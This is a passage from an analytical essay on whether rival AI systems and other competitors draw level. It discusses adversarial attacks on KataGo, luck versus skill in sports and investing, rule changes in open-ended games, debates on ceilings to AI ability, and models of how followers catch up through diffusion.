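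The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary of the work, reports that successful attacks on defended versions needed more computation. One attacker newly trained against the nine-round KataGo won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. However, more training on ring positions did not steadily lower the attackers' win rates. The May 2024 version had received more of this training than the December 2023 version and lost more often, though to a different attacker. Tseng and colleagues attacked no newer version, so their results don't settle whether today's KataGo is robust. Wang and colleagues thought much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks too hard to find.

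Self-play is a likely source of the problem, although idealised forms of it lead, in theory, to a player that nobody can exploit. A program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions it misjudges, because its opponent misjudges them too. The passing trick and the ring attack both worked by steering games into positions that a good player would have had no reason to create.

### Ratings and exploitability in other games

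Work since 2025 on three other games suggests that ratings don't predict exploitability, and that developers therefore can't judge a program's weaknesses from its ordinary results.

Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, studied a card game in which players cannot see each other's hands. The champion program, ByteRL, chooses its moves without looking ahead. Rubin built a program that guesses what the opponent might hold and searches through possible turns. One version was practically level with ByteRL in direct matches, scoring 50.5%, but it was harder for a specially trained opponent to beat. When Rubin trained an attacker against each program, the attacker won 90.1% of its games against ByteRL and 61.9% against the searching program.

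The size of that gap is uncertain, partly because Rubin ran only one attack on each version. The searching program also knew the contents of the opponent's deck in the attack tests, which may explain some of its resistance. It did not have that knowledge in the match where it scored 50.5%. Rubin did not compare either program with human players, so there is no evidence that they are superhuman.

Ding (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite pattern in the fighting game Street Fighter II, where programs with much higher ratings were only slightly less exploitable. Ding trained programs with five methods and picked the highest-rated one from each. Among those playing on the left side of the screen, ratings ranged from 1079 to 1682, a gap at which the Elo formula predicts that the higher-rated player will score 97%. Yet attackers won 94% of their games against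 the highest-rated program and 100% against the lowest-rated.

The highest-rated of these programs was easy to exploit, even though it had trained against a varied group of opponents, including some trained to exploit it. Czarnecki and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both suggest this kind of training as a way to deal with cycles. But these programs were far from superhuman. The game's built-in computer opponent beat most of them, and human players could beat them fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

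Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *VGC-Bench*, found cycles and highly exploitable programs in competitive Pokémon, where each player commands a team of creatures with different strengths. In matches of 100 games, one program beat a second by 83 to 17, the second beat a third by the same score, and the third beat the first by 62 to 38. The researchers also trained a new program to beat the highest-rated one in each of four settings, with 1, 3, 10 and 30 possible teams, and in every setting the new program came to win about 100% of its games. The highest-rated programs were not superhuman either. The best one won some games against an expert who had qualified for the world championships, but only two of five against a less accomplished player, and strong humans learned to beat it after enough games.

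So exploitability can differ widely between programs of equal rating and be almost the same in programs whose ratings are far apart. Only the Go experiments show that a superhuman program can still be exploitable.

### Superhuman and near-perfect play

The spinning top hypothesis concerns players close to the best that the rules allow, and KataGo, like Stockfish, can be far above every human without being near that limit. Wang and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the hypothesis, because KataGo is extremely strong and the cycle they found is large. But KataGo was evidently well below the limit, at least in games with large rings, since a near-perfect player would not lose almost every game to an opponent that makes such poor moves. The attacker's win rate also fell from 97% to 72% as KataGo searched more, which fits the hypothesis, although that drop took more than 2,000 times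 as many visits.

This reconciliation makes the hypothesis less useful for prediction. Nobody can measure how far a Go program is from perfect play, or therefore tell in advance when one will be strong enough for the cycles to disappear. Someone who had seen only KataGo's record against professionals and other programs might well have placed it near the tip.

The same doubt applies to chess engines. They draw most of their games against other engines, but most of those opponents are also built to play well in general, so the matches are a poor test of what a specialist could do. Chess may still be safer than Go, because a specialist could win only if the engine made mistakes too large for it to still draw. A game of Go normally has a winner, so a single large mistake is more likely to decide it. Wang and colleagues attacked only Go programs, and they acknowledge that these could be unusually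 vulnerable.

This weakens the argument from draws, which claims that rivals will tie once they are all extremely capable. Two superhuman programs might tie for years because they share blind spots, until a third program finds one. The third program doesn't have to be better overall, and its success against one rival may not carry over to the other. Without retraining, the ring attacker won only 6.1% of games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

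### What a real rival would allow

The attackers had advantages that a competitor might not have. They could consult KataGo's network about any position and play against it as often as they needed, and the network never changed. A company or an army would try to keep its systems secret and would change them after a few suspicious defeats. Training the ring attacker also took about 2,200 days of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines.

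Retraining a program helps a great deal against a fixed attack. After a few months of training on ring positions, KataGo won all 50 games against the original attacker using only 32 visits per move. In the simulated arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest a program might be much harder to beat if it kept learning while an attacker probed it. An exploit may therefore bring only a brief lead in a long series of contests, though it matters more if the attacker can do lasting damage with the first win.

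Keeping a program secret protects it less than it seems to, because an attacker could find a weakness in an open system and use it against a closed one built on similar principles. The expert who beat KataGo on the public server had no access to that program's network and relied on what the attacking program had learned from another copy. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat several programs, including FineArt, whose code Tencent has not published.

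The defender also can't count on finding the weakness first. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to practise and analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw before they trained a program to look for one.

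## Does luck decide more when rivals are equally skilled?

The attackers beat KataGo by finding a weakness, but a weaker player can also win by luck. Luck decides more contests when the players are close in skill, so if everyone in a field improves and the differences between them shrink, chance accounts for more of the difference in their results. The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin calls this the paradox of skill. In an interview with the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, he credited the idea to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who had used it to explain a puzzle in baseball.

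### The last .400 hitters

A baseball player's batting average is the share of official attempts that produce a hit, so a .400 hitter succeeds in 40% of them. Between 1901 and 1930, at least one player hit .400 in nine seasons. Ted Williams hit .406 in 1941, and nobody in the American or National League has reached .400 since. Several players in the Negro Leagues, whose records Major League Baseball now also recognises, hit .400 later in the 1940s. Those leagues played much shorter seasons, which make extreme averages more likely.

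The American League's overall batting average was .259 in 1911–20, when someone hit .400 in three of the seasons, and .257 in 1951–60, when nobody did. A general decline in batting therefore doesn't explain the loss of .400 hitters. In *Losing the Edge*, Gould suggested that the spread of averages had narrowed as teams learned where fielders should stand and how to pitch to each batter. If so, the worst regular batters should also have moved closer to the league average.

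To check, Gould compared each league's five highest and five lowest batting averages with its overall average, year by year. The best batters were 91 points (thousandths) above the overall average in the nineteenth century, 81 points from 1901 to 1930, and 69 points after that. The worst batters were at first 71 points below it, and that gap shrank to the mid-40s early in the twentieth century and the mid-30s later, but widened again in the 1970s, after both leagues had added teams.

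The highest batting averages can fall even if the best players stay just as good. *Minimum Quality Standards in Baseball* (Miceli, 2005) presents a model in which a player's batting average depends on their ability relative to the league's average ability. Suppose abilities are spread evenly between 50 and 100. The league's average is then 75, and the best player is 33% above it. If better scouting keeps out everyone below 80, the average rises to 90, and the same player is only 11% above it.

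Mauboussin's book *The Success Equation* (2012) applies Gould's argument to other sports, business and investing. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Luck versus Skill in Investing* (2012), a review of the book, Williams's 1941 batting average was four standard deviations above the mean. A standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their average. A batter four standard deviations above the mean in 2011 would have hit only .380.

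The review also gives Mauboussin's figures for the men's Olympic marathon. Between 1932 and 2008 the winning time fell by about 25 minutes, and the gap between first and twentieth place shrank from 40 minutes to 9. The twentieth runner's time improved by about 56 minutes, more than twice as much as the winner's. Some of the narrowing comes from larger fields, because the twentieth-best of many runners is likely to be closer to the winner than the twentieth-best of a few.

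### Splitting results into skill and luck

Mauboussin's model, in Hedge Fund Alpha's *From the Vaults* (2013), has two jars of numbered cards, one for skill and one for luck. Each competitor draws a card from each jar, and the result is the sum. Hitting .406 took a very high card from both. If the two draws are independent, their variances, which are the squares of their standard deviations, add up:

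variance of results = variance of skill + variance of luck

Suppose luck has a standard deviation of 5 and skill a standard deviation of 10. Luck's share of the variance in results is 25/(100 + 25), or 20%. If competitors become more alike and the standard deviation of skill falls to 2, luck's share rises to 25/(4 + 25), or 86%, although the amount of luck hasn't changed. Averaging each competitor's results over 100 independent contests divides the variance of luck by 100 and leaves skill unchanged, so luck's share falls to 0.25/(4 + 0.25), or 6%.

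Luck's effect on batting averages is easy to estimate. Orzel, a physicist, simulated many seasons for two imaginary batters who each had a 33% chance of a hit at every attempt. Their season averages had standard deviations of 21 and 25 points from chance alone, and one batter beat the other in 58% of their head-to-head comparisons.

Luck in this formula means everything that skill doesn't explain, so it can be large even in a game without dice. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, separated two reasons why underdogs win. One is pure chance, which would let even a hopeless player win sometimes, and the other is that the players are close in skill. They measured skill in levels, where a player one level higher wins 73% of games. Typical opponents in six sports and games were 0.7 (Scrabble) to 1.8 (a video game) levels apart, and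 in most cases these small gaps explained the upsets without any pure chance. Chess has many levels from beginner to grandmaster, but the players in a masters' tournament span only a few of them.

The formula also leaves out the cycles described in the previous section, in which the result depends on who plays whom. *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (2020) accounts for these separately by dividing the variance into skill, chance and non-transitivity.

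### One decisive contest or many small ones

Suppose one rival is 2 points more skilled than another, and each one's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The better rival wins a single contest 61% of the time, but has the higher total over 100 independent contests 99.8% of the time. A slight edge therefore matters much more to an insurer that writes thousands of small policies than to a state that fights one war.

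Even 100 contests may be too few to show who is better. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points. On questions that are close to even, the worse forecaster comes out ahead 16% of the time after 100 questions and 2% of the time after 400. MacKay had won a World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 points a match, but calculated that a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, so the win was probably luck.

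These calculations assume that luck in one contest has no effect on the next. Parshakov (2026), in *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs*, studied the team shooting game Counter-Strike, where a team that wins a round earns money for better weapons in the next one. If the results of N contests have a correlation of ρ with one another, they contain only as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent contests. Parshakov estimated ρ at 0.074, which makes 15 rounds worth about seven. If luck in the 100 contests above were correlated to the same degree, they would count as only 12, and luck's share would be 34% instead of 6%. More contests would barely help, because the count can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 13.5.

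Many small contests can also act as one decisive contest if whoever wins most of them takes the whole prize. According to *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (2026), a theoretical study of competition on several fronts, this rule can make modest efforts worthless and lead a competitor to withdraw. Rewarding partial success avoids this but may give competitors less reason to try harder.

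Competitors can sometimes choose how much luck to allow. Mauboussin advises the stronger side to keep a contest simple and the weaker side to complicate it, for example with guerrilla tactics instead of open battle. MacKay did something similar while leading the forecasting tournament, switching to more cautious forecasts for the last few matches. These turned out to be nearly the same as the second-place player's, so the gap between them could hardly change. If only first place earns a prize, players who are behind do better with extreme forecasts that they don't believe. A rival who is slightly behind may therefore try to replace a long series of small contests with one big gamble.

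### Equal rivals can end far apart

Equally strong chess engines usually draw because the rules let a player with a disadvantage escape defeat. Many other contests leave no room for a draw, so one of the equal rivals wins, and nobody can predict which. Parity then means equal chances of winning rather than a stalemate. For example, if two equal companies compete for a licence that only one can hold, each has an even chance of getting it, but one will end up without it.

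Luck can also produce a lasting hierarchy among equals. *Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) models a league in which all teams start identical. The first results are random. After that, the team with the better record wins each game with a fixed probability, say 75%. After many games, the teams' win rates are spread evenly between 25% and 75%, and only early luck separates the top team from the rest. Playing more games doesn't remove the effect of this luck, because each win improves a team's chances of winning the next.

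With its probability set to 59%, the model closely reproduces the spread of win rates in Major League Baseball over a century. Lasting differences in skill could produce a similar spread, so this doesn't show that the teams were equal. The model's central assumption is plausible wherever winners can reinvest what they win, as companies do with profits, but it is false for chess engines, which start every game afresh.

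### When better players don't become more alike

The paradox requires only that differences in skill shrink, so it can hold with or without a ceiling on ability. Gould believed in a ceiling, and in *Full House*, quoted in the Star Tribune (1996), he wrote that average players had moved closer to a "right wall" of human ability. A bicycle race across the United States is consistent with this view. According to the Los Angeles Times (1996), the record fell from over 12 days to under 8 in the race's first decade, then stood for five years while half the riders routinely beat earlier records. Marathon winners, by contrast, kept getting faster while the gap between them and the rest of the field narrowed. Luck's share of the outcome can grow in either case, because the followers improved more than the leader.

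Professional basketball is an exception to the narrowing. Nelson (2020), an investment analyst, points out in *The Success Equation Book Review* that Mauboussin's own book reports a growing spread of results there, even though players have improved. Mauboussin attributes this to the wide variation among very tall players. Teams can't reproduce height by copying each other's training methods.

As the formula predicts, luck also seems to matter less in basketball. *How often does the best team win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) used betting odds to estimate the strength of every team in the four main North American leagues. Differences between teams were largest in basketball, while baseball and ice hockey games were much closer to coin flips. Ben-Naim and colleagues counted how often the team with the worse record won and found no clear long-term trend in basketball or ice hockey, so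 improvement alone doesn't make a sport less predictable.

Baseball pitching may be an exception. A batter wins the Triple Crown by leading the league in batting average, home runs and runs batted in, and pitchers have a similar award. Andres, in *Can Stephen Jay Gould's theory explain...?*, counted nine batting winners in the 34 seasons before 1967 and only one afterwards. Pitchers have presumably improved too, but they won seven Triple Crowns in the earlier period and ten in the later, longer one. This is weak evidence against narrowing, because a pitcher's Triple Crown depends heavily on teammates.

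### Luck among the most successful

Even a little luck can determine who comes first in a large field. In *Extremely Successful?* (CFA Institute, 2022), the investment writer Joachim Klement simulated 10,000 investors whose skill and luck were each spread evenly between 0 and 100. Skill made up 95% of an investor's score and luck 5%. Since variance depends on the squares of these weights, luck accounted for about 0.3% of the variance in scores. Of the top 10% of performers, 94% were also in the top 10% for skill. But only half of the top 1% were in the top 1% for skill, and only one in ten of the top 0.1% were in the top 0.1% for skill.

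The ten most skilled investors in such a field differ by about a tenth of a point in skill, while luck can add up to five points to a score. But an investor in this model needs skill in roughly the top 1% to have a chance of finishing in the top 0.1%. Luck determines who wins within that small group of highly skilled near-equals, so Klement goes too far in concluding that extreme success is almost entirely due to luck. The simulation also caps skill at 100. If a few investors were far more skilled than everyone else, luckier rivals would beat them less often.

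### Is the idea overused in investing?

Mauboussin applies the paradox to professional investors, whose results relative to the market have become more alike over time. Nelson replies that fund managers may have become more conformist. Clients and employers often judge them against a market index, so they buy much the same shares as those in the index. Mauboussin's own book reports that the average share of a fund's portfolio that differs from its index fell from 75% in 1980 to about 60% in 2010. Nelson adds that actively managed funds hold only about 15% of the stock market, so their results are weak evidence about other investors. Skill may also show up in things other than results relative to the market. *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* found large differences that lasted up to ten years, mostly in how much money the funds managed.

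Nelson makes a similar objection about baseball, where players now try for home runs at the expense of their batting averages. Miceli had considered this explanation and objected that the league-wide average had stayed steady. But rule-makers have repeatedly adjusted the game to keep batters and pitchers in balance, which could hide the effect on that average.

Mauboussin gives skill a larger role than the critics suggest. In a summary published by Hedge Fund Alpha, he argues that skill relative to the other participants is what counts, and that profitable differences persist in some places, such as where institutions trade against individuals. The summary includes the story of a businessman who worked hard at poker in his youth until an uncle advised him to spend the time "finding weak games" instead.

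This doesn't answer the point about conformity. In the earlier example, the variance of results fell from 125 to 29 because skill became more uniform, and luck's share rose to 86%. If fund managers instead buy the same shares, their good and bad luck becomes more alike too, and the variance could fall from 125 to 29 while luck's share stays at 20%. So a narrower spread of returns doesn't by itself show that luck matters more. The baseball evidence is better because we can calculate the luck in a season of a given length, and it has hardly changed. Most of the narrowing must therefore come from the players and how they play.

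## Do competitions without fixed rules have a ceiling?

In an open-ended competition, the competitors can change the rules themselves, whereas in baseball officials change them. For example, one of two ferry companies on the same river might buy a faster type of boat, which is a new move. It might persuade the town to grant it an exclusive licence, which changes the prize. It might also bring in an ally by selling joint tickets with a railway, or leave the contest by selling its boats.

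A new move can break a tie between perfect players. The minimax theorem gives a game value only for a fixed list of strategies. Suppose one rock-paper-scissors player may also show a well. Rock and scissors fall into the well and lose, but paper covers it and wins. The player with the well can choose paper, scissors and well with probabilities 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9. The average result against rock is then 2/9 − 4/9 + 3/9 = 1/9, and it is the same against paper and scissors. The game value rises from 0 to 1/9, so the other player loses on average even with perfect play. If both players may show the well, the value returns to 0.

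### Changing the rules under fixed strategies

In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) changed the rules of two games and recorded how the players' results shifted. The first was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. In the original version, each player got 6 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 points and the cooperator got none.

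The researchers played every pair of 30 strategies against each other for 100 rounds and scored each pairing so that the two players' results added up to 1. They then repeated the tournament with 20 other sets of payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 100 changed nothing. With another set, every strategy scored exactly 0.5, and with a third, the cooperative strategies, which had done badly before, came out ahead.

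A short calculation explains these results. Whenever both players make the same choice, they get the same number of points. Only the other rounds separate them. If a lone defector gets T points and a lone cooperator gets S, then one player's lead at the end of a match is

lead = (T − S) × (a − b)

where a is the number of rounds in which only that player defected, and b is the number in which only the opponent did. If the strategies take no account of the payoffs, a and b stay the same when the payoffs change. Who wins then depends only on whether T is larger than S, which sorts the 20 changes into three groups.

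| Payoffs after the change | Number of changes | Result of each pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Lone defector still gets more | 7 | Same winner as before |
| Both get the same | 6 | Level |
| Lone cooperator gets more | 7 | Winner and loser swap places |

The seven changes in the last row are the ones Kejriwal and colleagues found most disruptive. The level results in the middle row can hide large differences in points between pairs. Under one of those changes, both players got 20,000 points if they chose differently and 60 if they chose alike. Some pairs would have earned hundreds of times as much as others, but every player scored 0.5.

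The calculation also explains why tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, was among the steadiest strategies. It can be the lone cooperator in at most one more round than it is the lone defector, so its score ends up close to its opponent's whatever the payoffs. Strategies that always cooperated or always defected averaged scores between about 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the change.

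In the second game, two-player poker, the researchers tested ten programs and five rule changes, with 1,000 hands for each pairing. The players' shares of the money changed little when the researchers shuffled the ranking of the hands, shuffled the ranking of the cards or removed every card below ten. The shares changed more when players had to swap hands before the showdown (by 0.09 on average) or could only bet everything or fold after the first three shared cards (by 0.07). Programs that always called or always raised were the most sensitive to the rule changes.

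A program that acted at random had the highest average score under the changed rules. Kejriwal and colleagues attribute this to the program having no pattern for a new rule to disrupt. But it had already been winning under the normal rules, taking 76% of the money from one of the most elaborate of the ten programs. Programs that lose to random play are a poor guide to how strong players would cope with changed rules.

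The researchers kept every strategy in both games fixed to measure the damage a rule change does before anyone responds. A real player who noticed that lone cooperators now came out ahead could start cooperating. The experiments therefore show that a ranking can collapse suddenly, but not whether the old leader would recover sooner than its rivals. The researchers also picked the rule changes, whereas a competitor would look for changes that favour its own strengths.

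### A card game that no program can play perfectly

Even fixed rules don't guarantee that a best strategy exists, or that anyone could compute it. *Magic: The Gathering* is a card game in which players build their own decks from more than 20,000 cards. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) mention a *Magic* position in which each player names a number and the higher number wins. There is always a higher number, so there is no best choice. The minimax theorem doesn't apply, because it requires a finite number of strategies. In practice, whoever could write down the larger number in the time available would win.

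Their main proof concerns positions in which neither player has any choices left. It builds a Turing machine out of cards. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer that reads one symbol at a time from a long tape, replaces it according to a table of instructions, and moves one cell to the left or right. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop. The card version works as follows:

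1. A collection of creatures represents the tape. Each creature's type stands for a symbol, and its toughness shows how far it is from the cell that the machine is reading.
2. The cards in play force one player to cast a spell that lowers every creature's toughness by two. Only the creature on the current cell dies, because its toughness is exactly two.
3. Another card responds to the death of that type of creature by creating a new one, which is the symbol the machine writes. The new creature's colour determines which way the machine moves.
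4. Two more forced spells strengthen the creatures on one side and weaken those on the other, so that every distance changes by one. Then the cycle starts again.
5. If the machine stops, the first player wins. If it runs forever, the rules of *Magic* declare a draw.

A program that could always determine who wins from such a position could also determine whether any Turing machine stops, which is impossible. The construction itself doesn't depend on chance or hidden cards, though a player would need the right opening draw to set it up on the first turn with a tournament-legal 60-card deck. *Magic* (2020), a follow-up paper, proved that optimal play is at least as hard as deciding which statements of arithmetic are true.

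Each of these positions still has a definite result, and people can work out many of them one by one, though no method can work for all of them. Ordinary games of *Magic* look nothing like these positions, and better players still beat worse ones. But the proof rules out a program that plays perfectly from every position, which a large enough computer could in principle do in chess. In *Magic*, rivals could keep improving forever without either having a program that always finds the best move.

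### A definition of open-endedness

Researchers in AI and artificial life also use the word "open-ended" for systems that keep producing new things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define this mathematically. A system produces a sequence of things, such as designs or programs, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, and let E stand for the average over chance. The sequence is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is an even later item T′ such that

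E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

and it is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is open-ended for an observer if there is always something further ahead that is harder to predict, and having seen more of the sequence always helps the observer predict it. A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because nothing about the noise is new once the observer has learned its pattern. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't either, because the earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

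Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to AdA, a program that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible variations. The sequence is AdA's successive versions, and the observer is a person who predicts what the next version will be able to do. Later versions solve tasks the person wouldn't have expected, so the sequence is novel. It is also learnable, because the training moves through the tasks in an order people can understand. But the novelty started to level off after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call AdA finitely open-ended, with a horizon of about that length. A more varied world and a larger neural network would have extended it.

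They also count AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers, because it kept finding ways to beat people who had studied its earlier play. Go is a bounded game, so a system can be open-ended in this sense within fixed rules, at least for as long as anyone is likely to watch.

The definition also doesn't settle whether a competition has a ceiling, because it measures surprise rather than performance. Fashion designers might surprise their customers forever without making better clothes. If battery capacity grew by exactly 5% every year, batteries would keep improving without surprising anyone.

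### What could limit performance

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggests a more practical approach in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is to ask how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and how soon. Economists would call this the marginal return to intelligence. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Amodei compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, which gains little by hiring more of them once it has run out of planes. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive simulator based on the essay, lists five things that can hold progress back however intelligent an AI system is: the time experiments take, missing data, the complexity of some systems, people, and the laws of physics.

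The laws of physics are fixed, but a physical limit often applies to only one method of doing something. For example, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and it limits how efficient an ordinary computer can become. Commenters in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum discussion of the essay, pointed out that a computer can avoid much of this energy use by running its intermediate steps backwards instead of erasing them. Such a machine would need more memory and about twice the time, but this limit would not apply to it.

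Computation sets another kind of limit. For some problems, each additional item doubles the time that the best known method takes. A computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Some critics of AI risk conclude from such limits that AI systems will never be much better than humans at real tasks. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that this ignores, among other things, how much a small advantage in intelligence can matter. Two delivery companies might both be far from the best possible routes for a thousand vans, but the one with slightly shorter routes can charge less and take the other's customers.

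Missing data can hold back even a very capable AI system. If it needs millions of examples of every job, it would have to wait years for people to collect them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems doing AI research could first invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a human does. The remaining data might then take only a few months to gather. This shorter delay depends on an invention that may be difficult.

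Experiments take time too, and some can't start until others have finished. Amodei guesses that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, but is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years' worth in a single year. A commenter in the forum discussion replied that AI systems could put more thought into avoiding such delays than humanity has ever put into any subject. Another expected human-like robots to speed up experiments at least tenfold.

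Some experiments also need people's consent. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss driverless cars and travel-booking programs, which have to fail in real conditions before their developers can correct them. Many people don't want to be passengers or customers while that happens. The economist Tyler Cowen, commenting at Marginal Revolution on Amodei's essay, expects slower progress than Amodei does because he considers human imperfections, institutions and laws more restrictive.

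Slow experiments and reluctant customers mostly limit how fast performance rises, not how high it can go. For example, a medicine may be the best possible one even if it takes ten years to test.

### Are most tasks unlike chess?

According to Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted that computers would surpass humans in fields from science to military conquest by as wide a margin as they had in chess. The article expresses doubt about this prediction.

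In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes the opposite view, that "most tasks aren't like chess". The talk distinguishes three limits on human ability. In chess, the limit is computation, which machines can supply in huge amounts. In writing, the limit is intrinsic to the task, so more computation wouldn't make anyone's work vastly better. In medical research, the limit is knowledge, which researchers must get from experiments and patients.

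Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can far outperform humans at relatively few real-world tasks. They argue that in many others, chance makes some errors unavoidable, and humans already make few avoidable ones. Their two examples are forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason why today's human error rate should be the minimum. There is no single human level in any field, and each apparent limit of genius has lasted only until somebody better came along or people had better tools. Evolution did not select humans for the best possible scores in forecasting contests. The reply compares assuming that today's best performance is the limit to seeing that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing can go faster.

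The two sides also disagree about driverless cars. AlphaZero learned chess in hours, but driverless cars took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the need for safety, which limited how quickly developers could expand testing from one round to the next. AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, the cars took so long because the software needed far more experience than a person does, and future software may need less. This is a good answer for driving but a weaker one for a medicine whose side effects take years to appear, because no one could observe them sooner, however quickly the AI learned.

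Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also wrote that the unavoidable error in forecasting isn't fixed. Better polls would reduce it, for example. They claim that trained teams with fairly simple tools can already make nearly the best forecasts possible with the available information. They define human ability as what people can do with their tools, including AI, so progress in AI raises human ability too.

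AI Futures Project makes a good case against assuming without evidence that the ceiling is at the human level, but its examples don't show how far above that level the ceiling is. People also break records while approaching a limit, though by smaller and smaller amounts. Narayanan and Kapoor's general argument doesn't show how far either, and the distance has to be measured task by task. *ai is not normal technology*, another critical response, argues that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will.

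Narayanan and Kapoor use chess as an example of a task that can be done much better than humans do it. People who expect rival AI systems to tie use it as an example of a task in which the best engines have little room left to improve. Both can be true, so even if most tasks are unlike chess in the first sense, that is no argument against ties. If humans are already close to the ceiling in a task, two AI systems that both match the best humans will be nearly level.

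### Whether, how far and when

It is often easier to tell whether a ceiling exists than how far it is above present ability, or whether rivals will reach it at the same time. Forethought argues that AI software, chip technology and chip production all have physical limits, so progress in each must eventually level off. But progress could slow long before reaching the limit, or continue for decades.

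Suppose two companies are developing the same kind of product. The best possible product scores 100, and both companies start at 0. Each year of work halves the gap between a company's score and 100, and one company starts a year before the other.

| Years since the leader started | Leader | Follower | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 97 | 94 | 3 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 0.1 |

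The leader is a year ahead throughout, but by the tenth year customers can hardly tell the products apart. If customers sign permanent contracts in the second year, the products converge too late to help the follower. If halving the remaining distance to the ceiling takes ten years instead of one, the leader is only halfway there after a decade.

The two companies might not have the same ceiling either. They face the same laws of physics, but they may differ in data, computing power and permission to experiment. If one country allows driverless cars on its public roads and another doesn't, only companies in the first can learn from the mistakes their cars make there. Better engineers may make up for some of the missing experience, but a company that can't test its cars on real roads may level off at a lower standard until the law changes.

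## If there is no ceiling, do leads last?

The two companies in the last example drew level because both were approaching the same best possible product. Without such a ceiling, the leader could keep improving forever, but its rival could still catch up through diffusion, the spread of a leader's methods or knowledge to followers. Followers can copy the leader, read what it publishes, buy its products or steal its secrets.

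In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead because its improvements soon spread to other countries, and importing knowledge costs less than producing it. For example, China's economy was then growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%. But human ancestors left chimpanzees far behind, because the genes that improved human brains could not spread to chimpanzees.

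### A model of catching up

In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) studied how education affects the spread of new technology. American farmers with more schooling, for instance, tended to adopt new methods earlier. Their model compares the best technology known with the technology in use. In *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) applied the model to leading and following countries, and it works for other rivals too.

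Let L be the leader's level and F the follower's. The leader grows at a rate g, and the follower closes a share c of the gap each year:

dL/dt = gL

dF/dt = c(L − F)

A follower that is far behind grows quickly, and its growth slows as it gets closer. The ratio between the two settles when both grow equally fast, which happens when c(L − F)/F = g. The follower is then at

F/L = c/(c + g)

and it is ln(1 + g/c)/g years behind, meaning that the leader was at the follower's present level that long ago.

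Suppose c is 0.6. If g is 0.2, which compounds to about 22% a year, the follower settles at 75% of the leader's level and is 1.4 years behind. If g is 0.6, or about 82% a year, the follower settles at 50% and is 1.2 years behind. With the higher g, the race looks closer if the lead is measured in time but less close if it is measured in ability.

In this model, a follower that only copies can't overtake the leader, or even draw level while the leader keeps growing. A follower that also invents gets closer. If its own inventions add 0.3 to its growth rate in the second case, it settles at 67% instead of 50%.

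The model can overstate the growth of followers that are very far behind, because it puts no limit on how fast they can grow. A country with few engineers may be unable to use the most advanced methods. Benhabib and Spiegel therefore also considered a version in which copying adds c(1 − F/L) to the follower's growth rate, and so never adds more than c. The table compares the two versions for c = 0.6 and a follower that invents nothing.

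| Leader's growth rate | Original model | Limited copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% of leader's level, 1.4 years behind | 67%, 2.0 years behind |
| 0.4 | 60%, 1.3 years behind | 33%, 2.7 years behind |
| 0.6 | 50%, 1.2 years behind | Falls ever further behind |

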